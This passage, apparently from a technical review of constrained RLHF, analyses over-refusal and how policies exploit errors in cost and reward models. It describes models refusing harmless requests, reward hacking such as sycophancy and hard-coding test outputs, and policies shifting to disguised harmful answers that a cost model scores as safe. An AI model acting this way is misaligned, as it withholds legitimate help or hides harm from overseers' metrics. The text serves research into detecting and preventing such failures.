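*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested four models on 340 harmless prompts and found that those that refused fewer of them also tended to refuse fewer harmful prompts. DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9% of the harmless prompts and Llama-3.3 refused 5.4%. This seems to contradict Al Hasan and Biswas, but four models are too few to establish much of a pattern, and the two studies measured different things. A model that answers a harmful request with a warning or a safe alternative has not refused, but Al Hasan and Biswas would not count its answer as unsafe compliance.

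Removing a harm judge can also change both rates. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) transfers safety behaviour from one model to another by mixing their predictions while the second model writes, and a judge scores the text for harm. Without the judge, the system did 3.5 and 6.5 points better on two sets of harmful prompts, but its over-refusal on XSTest rose by 6.4 points. The judge mainly reduced unnecessary refusals. In constrained RLHF, the cost model is the main source of pressure to refuse, so removing it would probably have the opposite effect.

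### Refusals that cluster, and judges that disagree

A cost model that wrongly scores a topic as harmful should produce refusals that cluster around that topic, and such clusters are common. The 2023 paper that introduced the *XSTest* benchmark found that GPT-4 fully refused 16 of its 250 harmless prompts (6.4%). Thirteen of the 16 appear to be questions about the private details of fictional characters, a category in which GPT-4 refused 52% of the prompts. Two years later, *Beyond Over-Refusal* found high refusal rates in the same category, and also for role-play and harmless questions set in alarming contexts.

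Al Hasan and Biswas found that rates of over-refusal and unsafe compliance varied with the group of people a prompt mentioned. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful and neutral statements about minorities, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of benign prompts overall, but 16.32% of those mentioning Jewish people and 11.52% of those mentioning Latino people. Llama-3-8B declined to engage with a user who wrote only that they were proud of their Jewish heritage. Airavata complied unsafely with 8.99% of the hostile prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in the audit.

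The pattern is consistent with a harm signal that learned to associate some groups with hateful text and was trained on too little abuse aimed at others. Other explanations fit about as well. A policy can learn the same association from fine-tuning examples, and a reward model could favour a cautious reply whenever a prompt mentions a minority. The clusters do show that one overall rate can hide a large error, as it did in the worked example.

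Comparing rates between studies is risky. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless OR-Bench prompts in the audit, while the very similar Llama-3.1-8B refused 48.22% in *LLM-VA*. The most likely reason is that OR-Bench has a large full set and a much smaller hard subset, and the two studies probably used different ones. The XSTest rates also differ, at 4.22% in the audit and 16.57% in *LLM-VA*. Part of this gap may come from the denominator used in the audit. A rate of 4.22% doesn't correspond to a whole number of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, but it matches 19 out of 450, the size of the whole benchmark with its harmful prompts included. If all 19 refusals were of harmless prompts, the true over-refusal rate was 7.6%.

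Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two judges agreed closely on over-refusal but differed substantially on unsafe compliance. This makes blind spots harder to study, because the disagreement between judges may be larger than a small rise in unsafe compliance.

### Over-refusal under correct labels

A model can learn to refuse harmless requests even when every safety label is correct. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal in supervised fine-tuning to interference between training examples.

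A training example's gradient indicates how to change the model's parameters to make the target answer more likely. Refusals are much alike, so the gradients for refusing different harmful requests point in similar directions and add up, while the gradients for helpful answers, which vary far more, scatter. Chen and colleagues took harmless prompts that sound dangerous and computed one gradient for answering each prompt and another for refusing it. The gradients for refusing harmful requests overlapped more with the refusal gradients of these prompts, so training the model to refuse harmful requests also nudges it towards refusing harmless ones that sound dangerous.

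They express this with a refusal margin for a harmless prompt,

m = ln P(refusal) − ln P(helpful answer).

A small training step on the harmful examples changes m by approximately

η · ⟨g_refuse − g_help, ḡ⟩,

where η is the learning rate, ḡ is the combined gradient of the harmful examples, g_refuse and g_help are the two gradients for the harmless prompt, and the angle brackets measure how far two directions overlap. The margin rises whenever ḡ overlaps more with g_refuse than with g_help. If enough steps raise m from −1 to 0, the chance of the refusal, compared with that of the helpful answer, goes from 27% to 50%, although no example ever told the model to refuse that prompt.

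In Llama-2-7B-Chat, internal representations of harmful prompts and of harmless prompts that look harmful were visibly separate at layer 13 but increasingly overlapped in later layers. The model seems to have the information it needs to tell them apart about halfway through, then to lose some of it before it answers. However, this evidence comes from two-dimensional plots, which can make groups look more mixed than they are.

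To test the effect of correct labels, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three safety-trained chat models on 500 examples: 200 harmful requests paired with refusals, 200 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers, and 100 harmless requests that look harmful, also paired with helpful answers. The table shows failure rates before and after ordinary fine-tuning, as judged by GPT-5.1. The first two columns give the share of harmless prompts that the model didn't properly answer, and the last gives the rate of unsafe answers on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests.

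| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard subset | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, before | 30.2% | 37.8% | 10% |
| Gemma-7B, after | 19.1% | 41.9% | 4% |
| Llama-2-7B, before | 20.0% | 73.5% | 4% |
| Llama-2-7B, after | 10.2% | 34.0% | 4% |
| Llama-2-13B, before | 24.9% | 80.0% | 4% |
| Llama-2-13B, after | 10.2% | 41.0% | 3% |

Correct labels helped in most cases, but all three models still failed on at least a third of the hard harmless prompts. Gemma-7B became safer but got worse on these prompts, as expected if training examples interfere with each other. The researchers then took the gradients of the deceptively harmless examples and removed any component along the main directions of the refusal gradients. With the same labels, this change alone cut failures on the hard prompts by 6 to 11 points and changed JailbreakBench scores by no more than a point.

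These results do not entirely rule out bad labels as a cause, because each chat model had already been through its developer's safety training, which may have included many of them. The correct labels covered only the last 500 examples. The correction also tests the explanation only indirectly, because it leaves the harmful examples' gradients unchanged. The pull described by the formula remains, and the correction removes a tendency for the harmless examples to reinforce refusal too.

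Chen and colleagues used no cost model, multiplier or reinforcement learning, but their mechanism could still matter for constrained RLHF. The worked example assumed that a policy can choose its answer to each request independently, which is why over-refusal stayed at 12% at any λ when the costs were accurate. A neural network uses the same parameters for every request, so a higher λ that made it more likely to refuse harmful requests would also make it more likely to refuse harmless ones that sound similar. Over-refusal could then rise with λ even if every estimated cost were accurate. None of these studies tested this, but the possibility means that a trained policy's refusals can't be attributed to errors in its cost model without checking the estimated costs.

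### Reasoning, prompt mix and system prompts

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, propose another cause of over-refusal in models that reason before they answer. They suspect that the reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made. They gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts and scored the harmfulness of the reasoning and the final answer separately. Most of the reasoning never explored a harmful interpretation, and when it did, the answer tended to be harmful too. Kim and Kumar conclude that the models can't examine a dangerous reading of a prompt and then return to a safe answer, so they refuse ambiguous prompts by default. But the experiment used only harmful prompts, for which an immediate refusal is a good response, so it is stronger evidence for their account of how the models reason than for the link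 to over-refusal.

In their training setup, a learned harm score determines the reward for the final answer on harmful prompts, while the policy gets only a helpfulness reward on harmless prompts. The score therefore cannot directly penalise answers to harmless prompts, even if it overestimates their harm. They still had to mix in harmless prompts to stop the policy from refusing everything. The mix of prompts should matter in a similar way in constrained RLHF, because a policy that sees few harmless requests has little chance to earn reward by answering them, however accurate the cost model is.

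In an early reinforcement learning run, Kim and Kumar rewarded harmful reasoning on harmful prompts so that the policy would learn to explore and then recover. The reasoning also became more harmful on harmless prompts, where they did not reward it, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. The behaviour that spread was not refusal, but the result makes it more plausible that a policy trained under a high λ would carry its refusals over to harmless requests.

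Instructions given after training also affect how often a model refuses. In *XSTest*, Mistral's model fully refused two of the 250 harmless prompts and partly refused another two. With a system prompt telling it to be careful, it fully refused 24 and partly refused 23. A test of a deployed product therefore measures the combined effect of its training and its instructions.

### Control tasks with degraded constraint signals

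Experiments that corrupt a constraint signal and hold everything else fixed are easier to run in simple simulated worlds. *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) does this with a planner that steers a point across a two-dimensional map to a goal, around a circular obstacle and within a square boundary. The experiment involves no language model. The planner samples many candidate paths, keeps the best and samples again around them. A constraint margin measures the distance to the forbidden area, so a positive margin is safe, the reverse of the sign convention for cost.

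| Version | Closest distance to goal | Smallest distance from obstacle | Result over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0.21 | −0.85 | Arrives, crosses the obstacle |
| Exact margins | 0.23 | +0.67 | Arrives safely |
| Learned margins | 0.23 | +0.68 | Arrives safely |
| Learned margins, trained on half of the map | 3.31 | +0.61 | Never arrives |
| Exact margins plus random noise | 3.94 | +1.00 | Never arrives |
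| Exact margins, movement speed wrong by 80% | 0.23 | −0.27 | Arrives, breaks a constraint in three runs |

Both kinds of margin error made the planner too cautious. The version trained on half of the map had to guess about the region around the goal and treated safe ground as forbidden, just as a cost model might treat an unfamiliar but harmless answer as harmful. It could also have guessed the other way, but Roldan Sanchez and colleagues did not test a margin that was reliably too permissive. A margin signal that missed part of the obstacle would presumably have led the planner straight through it.

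The noise averaged zero, but a rough calculation suggests why it still made the planner cautious. The planner rates a path by its worst step. If the noise is independent at each of the eight steps the planner looks ahead, with a standard deviation of 0.35, the lowest of eight equal margins will come out about 0.5 too low on average, so the planner systematically overestimates danger. Safe RLHF limits average cost, in which random errors mostly cancel, so noise in a cost model's scores need not make the policy cautious in the same way.

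The wrong speed caused the dangerous failure. The margins were exact for the planner's predicted path, but the planner took a different one. Safe RLHF has no close counterpart to this kind of error, because its cost model scores an answer the policy has already written and does not have to predict one.

The effect of an error can also depend on what the algorithm prioritizes. In a harder task, a simulated arm had to push a block to a target without entering a forbidden area or leaving a lane. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues ran it with exact information and then with learned predictions of both the movement and the constraints. With learned predictions, an algorithm that prioritizes the constraints still rarely broke them, but the block ended 105 pixels from the target instead of 21. Their own algorithm, set to prioritize progress, left the block 58 pixels away instead of 21, and time in the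 forbidden area rose from 0.5% to 10.4%. The planner's settings also changed between the two experiments, so the learned predictions may not account for all of the difference.

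## How far a strong policy exploits harm the cost model misses

In red teaming, Dai and colleagues found harmful answers that training had not removed, but their experiments do not show whether stronger optimisation would have produced more. The closed-form policy lets us work out when it would.

### When stronger optimisation raises true harm

Optimisation gets stronger as β shrinks, so 1/β measures its strength. With λ fixed, differentiating the average true harm under the closed-form policy gives

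d E[C] / d(1/β) = Cov(C, R − λĈ).

The covariance is positive when the more harmful of the current policy's answers to a prompt tend to have higher combined scores. The formula averages this covariance over prompts, and stronger optimisation raises true harm if the average is positive and reduces it if the average is negative. The covariance changes as the policy changes, so it can start out negative and later turn positive.

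Suppose a harmful request has three possible answers. A refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2. An openly harmful answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of +4, which the cost model estimates correctly. A disguised harmful answer has a reward of 1.5 and a true cost of +4, but the cost model scores it at −2, the same as the refusal. The reference policy gives these answers 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, and λ stays at 1.

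| β | Openly harmful | Disguised | Average estimated cost | Average true harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 9% | 1% | −1.46 | −1.40 |
| 1.7 | 0.9% | 2.6% | −1.94 | −1.79 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 4.7% | −1.99 | −1.71 |
| 0.5 | under 0.01% | 18% | −2.00 | −0.91 |
| 0.2 | under 0.01% | 95% | −2.00 | +3.72 |
| 0.1 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | −2.00 | +4.00 |

At first the covariance is −1.86, because most of the harm comes from the openly harmful answer, which has the lowest score. Moderate optimisation therefore makes the policy safer. By β = 1 the policy rarely gives the openly harmful answer, the covariance is +0.37, and further optimisation mainly replaces refusals with disguised harm. The average estimated cost never gets worse, so a developer who watched only that number would see no problem in any row.

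Only the KL penalty holds the disguised answer back, and its protection is weak because it grows only with the logarithm of how rare the answer is relative to the refusal. The refusal starts out 90 times as common, and the disguised answer overtakes it once exp(1.5/β) exceeds 90, which happens when β falls below 1/3. Even if the refusal started out a million times as common, the disguised answer would still overtake it at Safe RLHF's β of 0.1.

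A real training run may never reach this optimum. PPO can reinforce only the answers that the policy samples, and a one-in-a-million answer will rarely appear when each prompt is sampled twice. The policy could still reach the optimum gradually, through mildly harmful answers that are more common, or by generalizing behavior learned on other prompts.

### A limit compared with a maximised score

In ordinary RLHF, the policy always gains from a higher reward, so it keeps gaining from answers that the reward model overrates. But in constrained RLHF, the average estimated cost only has to stay at or below a threshold. If it is well below the threshold, λ falls towards zero, and so does the policy's gain from lowering the estimated cost further.

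This does not help with the disguised answer. With a threshold of −1.9 and β at 0.1, λ in the example falls from 1 to about 0.19. The policy then gives the openly harmful answer 1.7% of the time, which brings the average estimated cost exactly to the threshold, and the disguised answer about 98% of the time. As with any blind spot, no value of λ affects the choice between the disguised answer and the refusal. Safe RLHF's objective also divides by 1 + λ, so a falling λ increases the weight on reward and makes the policy favour disguised harm more strongly.

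While the constraint binds, the policy's incentive to exploit the cost model's errors weakens but does not disappear. As long as λ is above zero, each point by which the cost model underestimates an answer's harm adds λ points to that answer's combined score.

The covariance formula can be adapted to a λ that moves to keep the average estimated cost at the threshold. Let M = C − Ĉ be the harm that the cost model misses, and let γ be the slope of the best straight-line fit of reward on estimated cost. The rate becomes

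d E[C] / d(1/β) = Cov(M, R − γĈ).

With a perfect cost model, the missed harm M is always zero, and stronger optimisation leaves true harm at the threshold. With an imperfect one, M grows as optimisation gets stronger if missed harm tends to occur with reward that the estimated cost does not account for, as when the cost model fails to flag useful but dangerous advice.

Random errors in the cost model can also make true harm rise as optimisation gets stronger, even if the model has no systematic bias. If the estimated cost is the true cost plus independent noise, the rate of increase is γ times the variance of the noise. γ is positive when harmful answers earn more reward, which Bai and colleagues' results suggest is common. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards high-cost answers for their reward, and the policy has to offset them with answers whose estimated cost is low, sometimes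 only by chance.

### Overoptimisation of reward models

The standard measurements of this effect concern reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human labellers because human labels are expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised policies against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

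They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The other method was PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs. Under both, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d),

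PPO: gold score = d(a − b·ln d),

where a and b depend on the proxy. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but β already stands for the KL penalty here.) In the first formula, a = 1 and b = 0.25 would put the peak at a KL of 4, and the whole gain would be gone by a KL of 16. Halving b would double the height of the peak and move it out to a KL of 16. The team fitted the best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, so its success there was a real prediction.

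Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. For PPO, *a* hardly changed with the proxy's size. More data also helped, although proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, expecting the larger one to overoptimise faster. The larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The proxy in the main comparison had 12 million parameters, 100 times fewer than the smaller policy and 500 times fewer than the larger one. On this evidence, the amount of exploitation depends much more on how weak the supervising reward model is than on how much larger the policy is. Two sizes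 cannot establish a trend, and the researchers list policy size among the questions that need more work.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" links the fall in gold score to two versions of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people start to aim for it. In the milder version, the proxy is the true score plus random noise, and optimisation selects partly for the noise. If the noise varies as much as the true score does, only half of any gain is real, but this alone would never make the gold score fall. The paper attributes the fall to the more severe version, in which the policy moves to answers unlike those the proxy learned from, and the proxy's scores stop tracking the gold model's. The random-noise result for constrained training corresponds to the mild version, and the disguised answer behaves more like the severe one.

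In these experiments, the KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score at that KL, so its effect was like that of early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings, but it agrees with the closed-form policy, where β determines how far the policy moves, not whether it moves in a good direction.

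They also calculate the benefit of retraining the proxy on fresh data during training, as Safe RLHF did in its three rounds. Splitting the same total distance over k rounds adds b·d·ln k to the final gold score, or about 1.1·b·d for three rounds, if a and b stay the same in every round. That assumption may be too optimistic for Safe RLHF, because its cost models became less accurate after the first round.

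The experiment treats the gold model's scores as the truth, so it cannot detect harm that comes from a mismatch between labels and what people actually want. If human labels for a cost model consistently missed some kind of harm, the gold score in an equivalent experiment would miss it too. Gao and colleagues add that their models were not capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that a policy with that ability might break the trends they found.

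### What later work revises

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the true scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Whatever method turns the comparisons into a policy, the average gain over the reference policy is at most

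σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where M here is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the policy may spend, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Labelled pairs can therefore support only a certain amount of optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 37%.

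The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The best gold score at each data size M closely followed the square root of ln M, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. Using ln M gave an R² of 0.990, and statistical tests could not distinguish it from the square root of ln M for that proxy. The finding that returns to more data diminish very quickly is therefore better supported than the exact formula.

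Aouad and colleagues simulated optimisation by choosing among, or reweighting, 8,192 stored answers to each of 128 prompts, instead of training policies. An answer that the reference policy gives once in a million attempts would almost never be in that pool, so the experiment would miss the rare exploits that a low β weights most heavily. Their KL budgets may not suit PPO, since Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation.

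Overoptimisation also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the overoptimisation formula for PPO also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's win rates replace the gold score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which is slight evidence against the idea that stronger policies always exploit more.

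More recent experiments count specific exploits directly. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters against frozen reward models. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when a user disputes it, and test gaming means passing a coding test by a trick such as hard-coding the expected output.

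| Measure | Before RL | PPO | PPO with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 |
| Test gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% |
| Coding problems solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% |

The KL penalty removed about 40% of the added sycophancy, a quarter of the added test gaming, and some of the real gains, roughly as Gao and colleagues' early-stopping account predicts. In a related test, a policy trained to game coding tests also became more sycophantic without being rewarded for it. If exploits of a cost model spread in the same way, a policy that found one blind spot might become less safe in other areas. Beigi and colleagues did not study cost models, so this is a guess.

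Exploitation can also make a policy too cautious. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) counts overcautious answers as a form of reward hacking, along with imitating a style without the substance. A reward model that overrates careful wording could therefore cause over-refusal even with a perfectly accurate cost model.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also treats overcautious refusal as reward hacking. One of its proposed repairs estimates how much of each response's reward comes from hacking and uses an adaptive multiplier to limit the average. According to the paper, this guarantees that hacking stays below the limit once training converges. But the guarantee covers only the hacking that the estimate detects, so a policy could stay within the limit while hacking in ways the estimate misses, just as a policy in Safe RLHF can exploit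 harm the cost model misses.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail much more badly if the scores include rare, enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the reward into true value plus an error. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, then some policy achieves arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the heavy tail comes from errors, that policy may be no better than the reference policy in true value.

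When rewards have heavy tails, a policy can raise its average reward at a low KL by giving a very high-scoring answer very rarely. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. A policy that scores above 100 once in every 100 attempts gains about 1.5 points on average, at a KL of about 0.08. Scoring above 1,000 once in every 1,000 attempts gives the same average gain at a KL of only about 0.013. With a normal distribution, which has light tails, rarer and higher scores require more KL. Scoring above 5 one time in five requires a KL of about 2.5, while scoring above 10 one time in ten requires about 5 for a similar average gain.

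Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the best policy's true value grows without limit as β shrinks. The result can fail without independence. In their counterexample, the error averages zero at every level of true value, but it varies widely for mediocre answers and is exactly zero for very good and very bad ones. Selecting for an extremely high sum of true value and error then yields mediocre answers with large positive errors.

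One study tested the tails of two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring thousands of random and generated texts and by searching for text that scored unusually high. The results mostly fitted light tails. For instance, a policy that used the best text from the search 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward at a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered only a tiny fraction of all possible texts, so a stronger one might find text that scores even higher.

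If open reward models have light-tailed errors, Gao and colleagues' falling gold scores need another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on true value, because the answers with the largest errors also tend to be bad. Such dependence would break the independence condition, and it seems very likely in cost models as well. When harm is phrased to pass for a refusal or neutral information, the cost model underestimates it because it is both harmful and well hidden.

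The dangerous extreme errors in a cost model are those that make an output look far too safe. If the cost model gave some meaningless string a cost of −1,000, a policy whose other answers averaged +1 could meet a threshold of −3 by producing that string 0.4% of the time. The cost limit might make this more attractive, because the policy needs only a fixed amount of apparent safety and the KL penalty favours the smallest departure from the reference policy that supplies it. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa and colleagues make a similar argument about rewards that level off, but they test only reward models. Safe RLHF penalises squared costs, which discourages extreme costs, but only on the cost model's training data. Confining costs to a fixed range would rule them out.

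### Harmlessness taught by a weaker model

Burns and colleagues found that a strong model achieved little of its potential when it learned people's preferences from a weak one. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used harmlessness as the task and studied where the strong model makes mistakes when it must also satisfy a conflicting goal.

The experiment used three sets of 4,000 pairs from a harmlessness dataset. The first set, with correct labels, was used to train a weak model. The weak model then labeled the second set, which was used to train a strong model, and the third set was used for testing. The models ranged from GPT-2 Base to GPT-2 XL, plus the larger OPT-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. In each combination, a smaller model taught a larger one to predict which of two answers was more harmless.

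The strong model trained under three conditions. Without conflict, it learned only from the weak model's labels. With explicit conflict, it earned an extra reward for leaning towards the harmful answer whenever it already preferred that answer. With implicit conflict, it also trained on 4,000 correctly labelled helpfulness comparisons. This last condition is the closest of the three to constrained RLHF.

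Yang and colleagues compute a deception score from the test pairs that the strong student model got right without conflict and wrong with it. The score is the share of these pairs that the student was able to judge and its weak teacher was not. They counted a model as able to judge a pair if, after training on correct labels, its confidence in the right answer reached 75%. The score was around or above 0.2 in both conflict conditions, and sometimes above 0.5, especially when the teacher was GPT-2-Base, the smallest model. With the other model held fixed, the score rose as the student became stronger and fell as the teacher improved.

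The pattern also appeared in models trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO, using only the weak model's choices, not its confidence. Those experiments added Mistral-7B as a student, and further runs used Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. Adding an intermediate model between teacher and student reduced the score somewhat.

The score measures where errors fall, not how many there are, so a score of 0.5 could describe ten new mistakes or a thousand. The experiments also do not establish that the strong model works out what its teacher cannot see and errs there on purpose, as the word "deception" suggests.

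Ordinary learning could produce the same pattern. When the weak model is 55% confident that an answer is the more harmless one, it trains the student towards a score gap of only 0.2. At 90%, the gap is 2.2. A helpfulness objective that shifts the gap by 0.5 in the other direction reverses the student's preference in the first case but not the second. The new mistakes are therefore concentrated where the weak model was unsure, even if the student has not learned where the weak model is unreliable.

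Yang and colleagues accept a version of this objection for the condition without conflict, where they cannot separate deception from the effect of bad labels. For the conflict conditions, they offer two pieces of evidence against it. With GPT-2-XL as the teacher, the deception score grew faster as the student got stronger than the share of test pairs that only the student could judge. But that share is the right baseline only if mistakes are randomly distributed, and the example above shows why they would not be. They also trained the student only on correct, confident labels, and the score did not improve. This is evidence that mislabelled examples are not the whole cause, but it does not rule out the ordinary explanation. A student with no examples from the areas where its teacher is unsure has to guess there, and its judgments would still be easy to reverse.

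Where the mistakes occur matters for safety whether or not they are deliberate, because λ responds only to harm that the cost model recognises. Their cause matters for predicting whether better labels would help. Better labels should reduce mistakes that come from weak supervision, but might do little against a policy that deliberately exploits gaps in the cost model.

These experiments, like those of Burns and colleagues, involve no reinforcement learning, so the strong model never searched for answers that its supervisor would misjudge. Its training labels also applied only to whole answers. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that supervision of generated text can be wrong about a single word, a phrase or a whole response, which makes the problem harder than ordinary classification.

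### Carrying the results over to cost models

None of these experiments varied the size or quality of the cost model relative to the strength of the policy in constrained RLHF. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which policies maximised reward models or strong models imitated weak labels.

The evidence on stronger policies seems to conflict. Gao and colleagues found about the same amount of overoptimisation at both policy sizes, while Yang and colleagues found that a stronger student makes a larger share of its new mistakes in cases its teacher cannot judge. These findings could both be true if the total amount of exploitation stays about the same but more of it occurs in cases the supervisor cannot judge. In constrained RLHF, that shift alone would make λ less effective.

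The finding most likely to carry over to cost models is that, with a weaker supervisor, true quality starts to fall after less optimisation. A cost model is the same kind of network as a reward model and learns partly from the same kind of comparisons. The exact formulas are less likely to carry over, because λ changes during training and the threshold holds the average cost steady. The cost model also learns from safety labels, which Gao and colleagues' proxies did not have.

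Researchers could test this directly by following Gao and colleagues' design. They would label answers with a large gold cost model, train cost models of several sizes on those labels, and use each one to supervise policies of several sizes at several values of β. The gold model would then measure true harm. Developers could also estimate the covariance during an ordinary run by having people judge the harm in a sample of the current policy's answers and comparing those judgments with R − λĈ. A clearly positive covariance would be a sign that a smaller β would make the policy more harmful. However, the estimate needs examples of the hidden harm, and if the policy gives such answers 1% of the time, 300 judged answers would contain about three.

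## Training methods that allow for an unreliable cost model

Most proposals for correcting constrained RLHF keep the reward model and the cost model and change how training uses the cost scores. These proposals guard against different errors, and their papers rarely measure over-refusal. Where they don't, the worked example of harmless and harmful requests gives a rough idea of the likely effect. With correct costs and a threshold of −1.7, the best policy in that example complies with 10% of harmful requests and refuses 12% of harmless ones. Methods that only make λ converge more reliably, such as Du and colleagues', solve the estimated problem better but do not correct errors in the estimates.

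### A margin for sampling error

Training sees only a sample of the policy's answers. If the sample happens to be mild, the policy can meet the limit during training and exceed it afterwards. High-confidence RLHF (HC-RLHF), the method proposed in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, replaces the usual constraint with

average Ĉ + K · (standard deviation of Ĉ) ≤ τ, where K = 4t/√B + 2t′/√n.

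B is the number of answers in a training batch and n is the number of prompts held back for a final test. The cut-offs t and t′ come from Student's t-test and are both about 1.3 at 90% confidence. The team chose the factors 4 and 2 because these values balanced safety and helpfulness well in its experiments.

After training, the policy answers the held-out prompts and the cost model scores the answers. HC-RLHF adds t′ times the standard error to the average score and releases the policy only if the total is within the threshold. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the developers may go back to the starting model. The team proves that the chance of releasing a policy whose average estimated cost exceeds the threshold is at most δ, which developers choose in advance. The proof assumes that the sample average is normally distributed and that users send the same mix of prompts as the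 test set.

The guarantee covers only the average of Ĉ. In the blind spot example, where the cost model missed half of the harmful requests, the estimated average was −1.7 but the true average was about −0.38. A held-out test on 4,000 prompts would add about 0.03 to the estimate, far less than the cost model's error of 1.3. Collecting more data makes this worse in one respect, because K shrinks towards zero as the sample grows while the cost model's error stays the same.

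The margin also makes the policy stricter, especially when the scores vary widely. With batches of 64 answers and 4,000 held-out prompts, K is about 0.69. In the worked example with correct costs, the margin cuts unsafe compliance from 10% to 0.9% and leaves over-refusal at 12%. But if the cost model overestimates the cost of helpful answers to harmless requests by 1, over-refusal rises to 81%, compared with 40% under the ordinary constraint. The overestimated answers raise both the average and the spread of the scores, and both increases tighten the constraint.

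HC-RLHF improves on Safe RLHF when the cost model's scores are so high that no policy can meet the threshold. Safe RLHF would keep raising λ and still produce a model, whereas HC-RLHF would return "No solution found", alerting developers to the problem. Developers would get no such warning about over-refusal, because a policy that refuses everything would usually pass the safety test.

The HC-RLHF experiments used three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 trials with the smallest model, at δ = 0.1, every policy passed the final test and none violated the constraint on a large held-out dataset. That fits the theory, since a method that failed 10% of the time would have no failures in 30 trials only about 4% of the time. In single runs with Llama-3.2-3B at thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the last two. These results are all measured with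 the learned cost, so they do not show whether the released policies were actually harmless.

On 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4 compared answers from Llama-3.2-3B models trained with HC-RLHF and with Safe RLHF. It preferred HC-RLHF's answers for helpfulness in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30. For harmlessness, it preferred HC-RLHF's in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29. The helpfulness gain is surprising because a tighter constraint cannot improve the best achievable balance of reward and KL penalty. The gain probably reflects differences in how well the training runs went. The comparisons do not measure refusals of harmless requests separately.

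### What zero means without safety labels

HC-RLHF also trains its cost model on harmlessness rankings alone, dropping Safe RLHF's safe/unsafe labels. The HC-RLHF paper describes these labels as artificially inflating the costs of harmful answers and deflating those of harmless ones. But the labels also tie a cost of zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. In a score trained only on rankings, the zero point is arbitrary.

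The ranking loss raises the cost of the more harmful answer in a pair and lowers the cost of the other by the same amount. If each cost were a separate number that started at zero, the two costs for a prompt would end up as mirror images, such as +1.5 and −1.5, and zero would mark the midpoint between the two answers that annotators happened to compare. The cost model would then underestimate harm when both answers are unsafe, because the milder one would get a negative cost, and overestimate it when both are safe, because the less safe one would get a positive cost. Real networks share parameters between prompts, so the symmetry would only be approximate, but nothing in the loss sets zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe answers.

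This weakens the guarantee further. The t-test can establish with 90% confidence that the average score is below 0 or below −12, but developers can't tell from either result how many answers are unsafe. They could partly fix this after training by asking people to label a sample of answers and finding the score at which people label half the answers unsafe. That would correct a shift common to all prompts, but not the separate shifts for individual topics such as medicines and tax.

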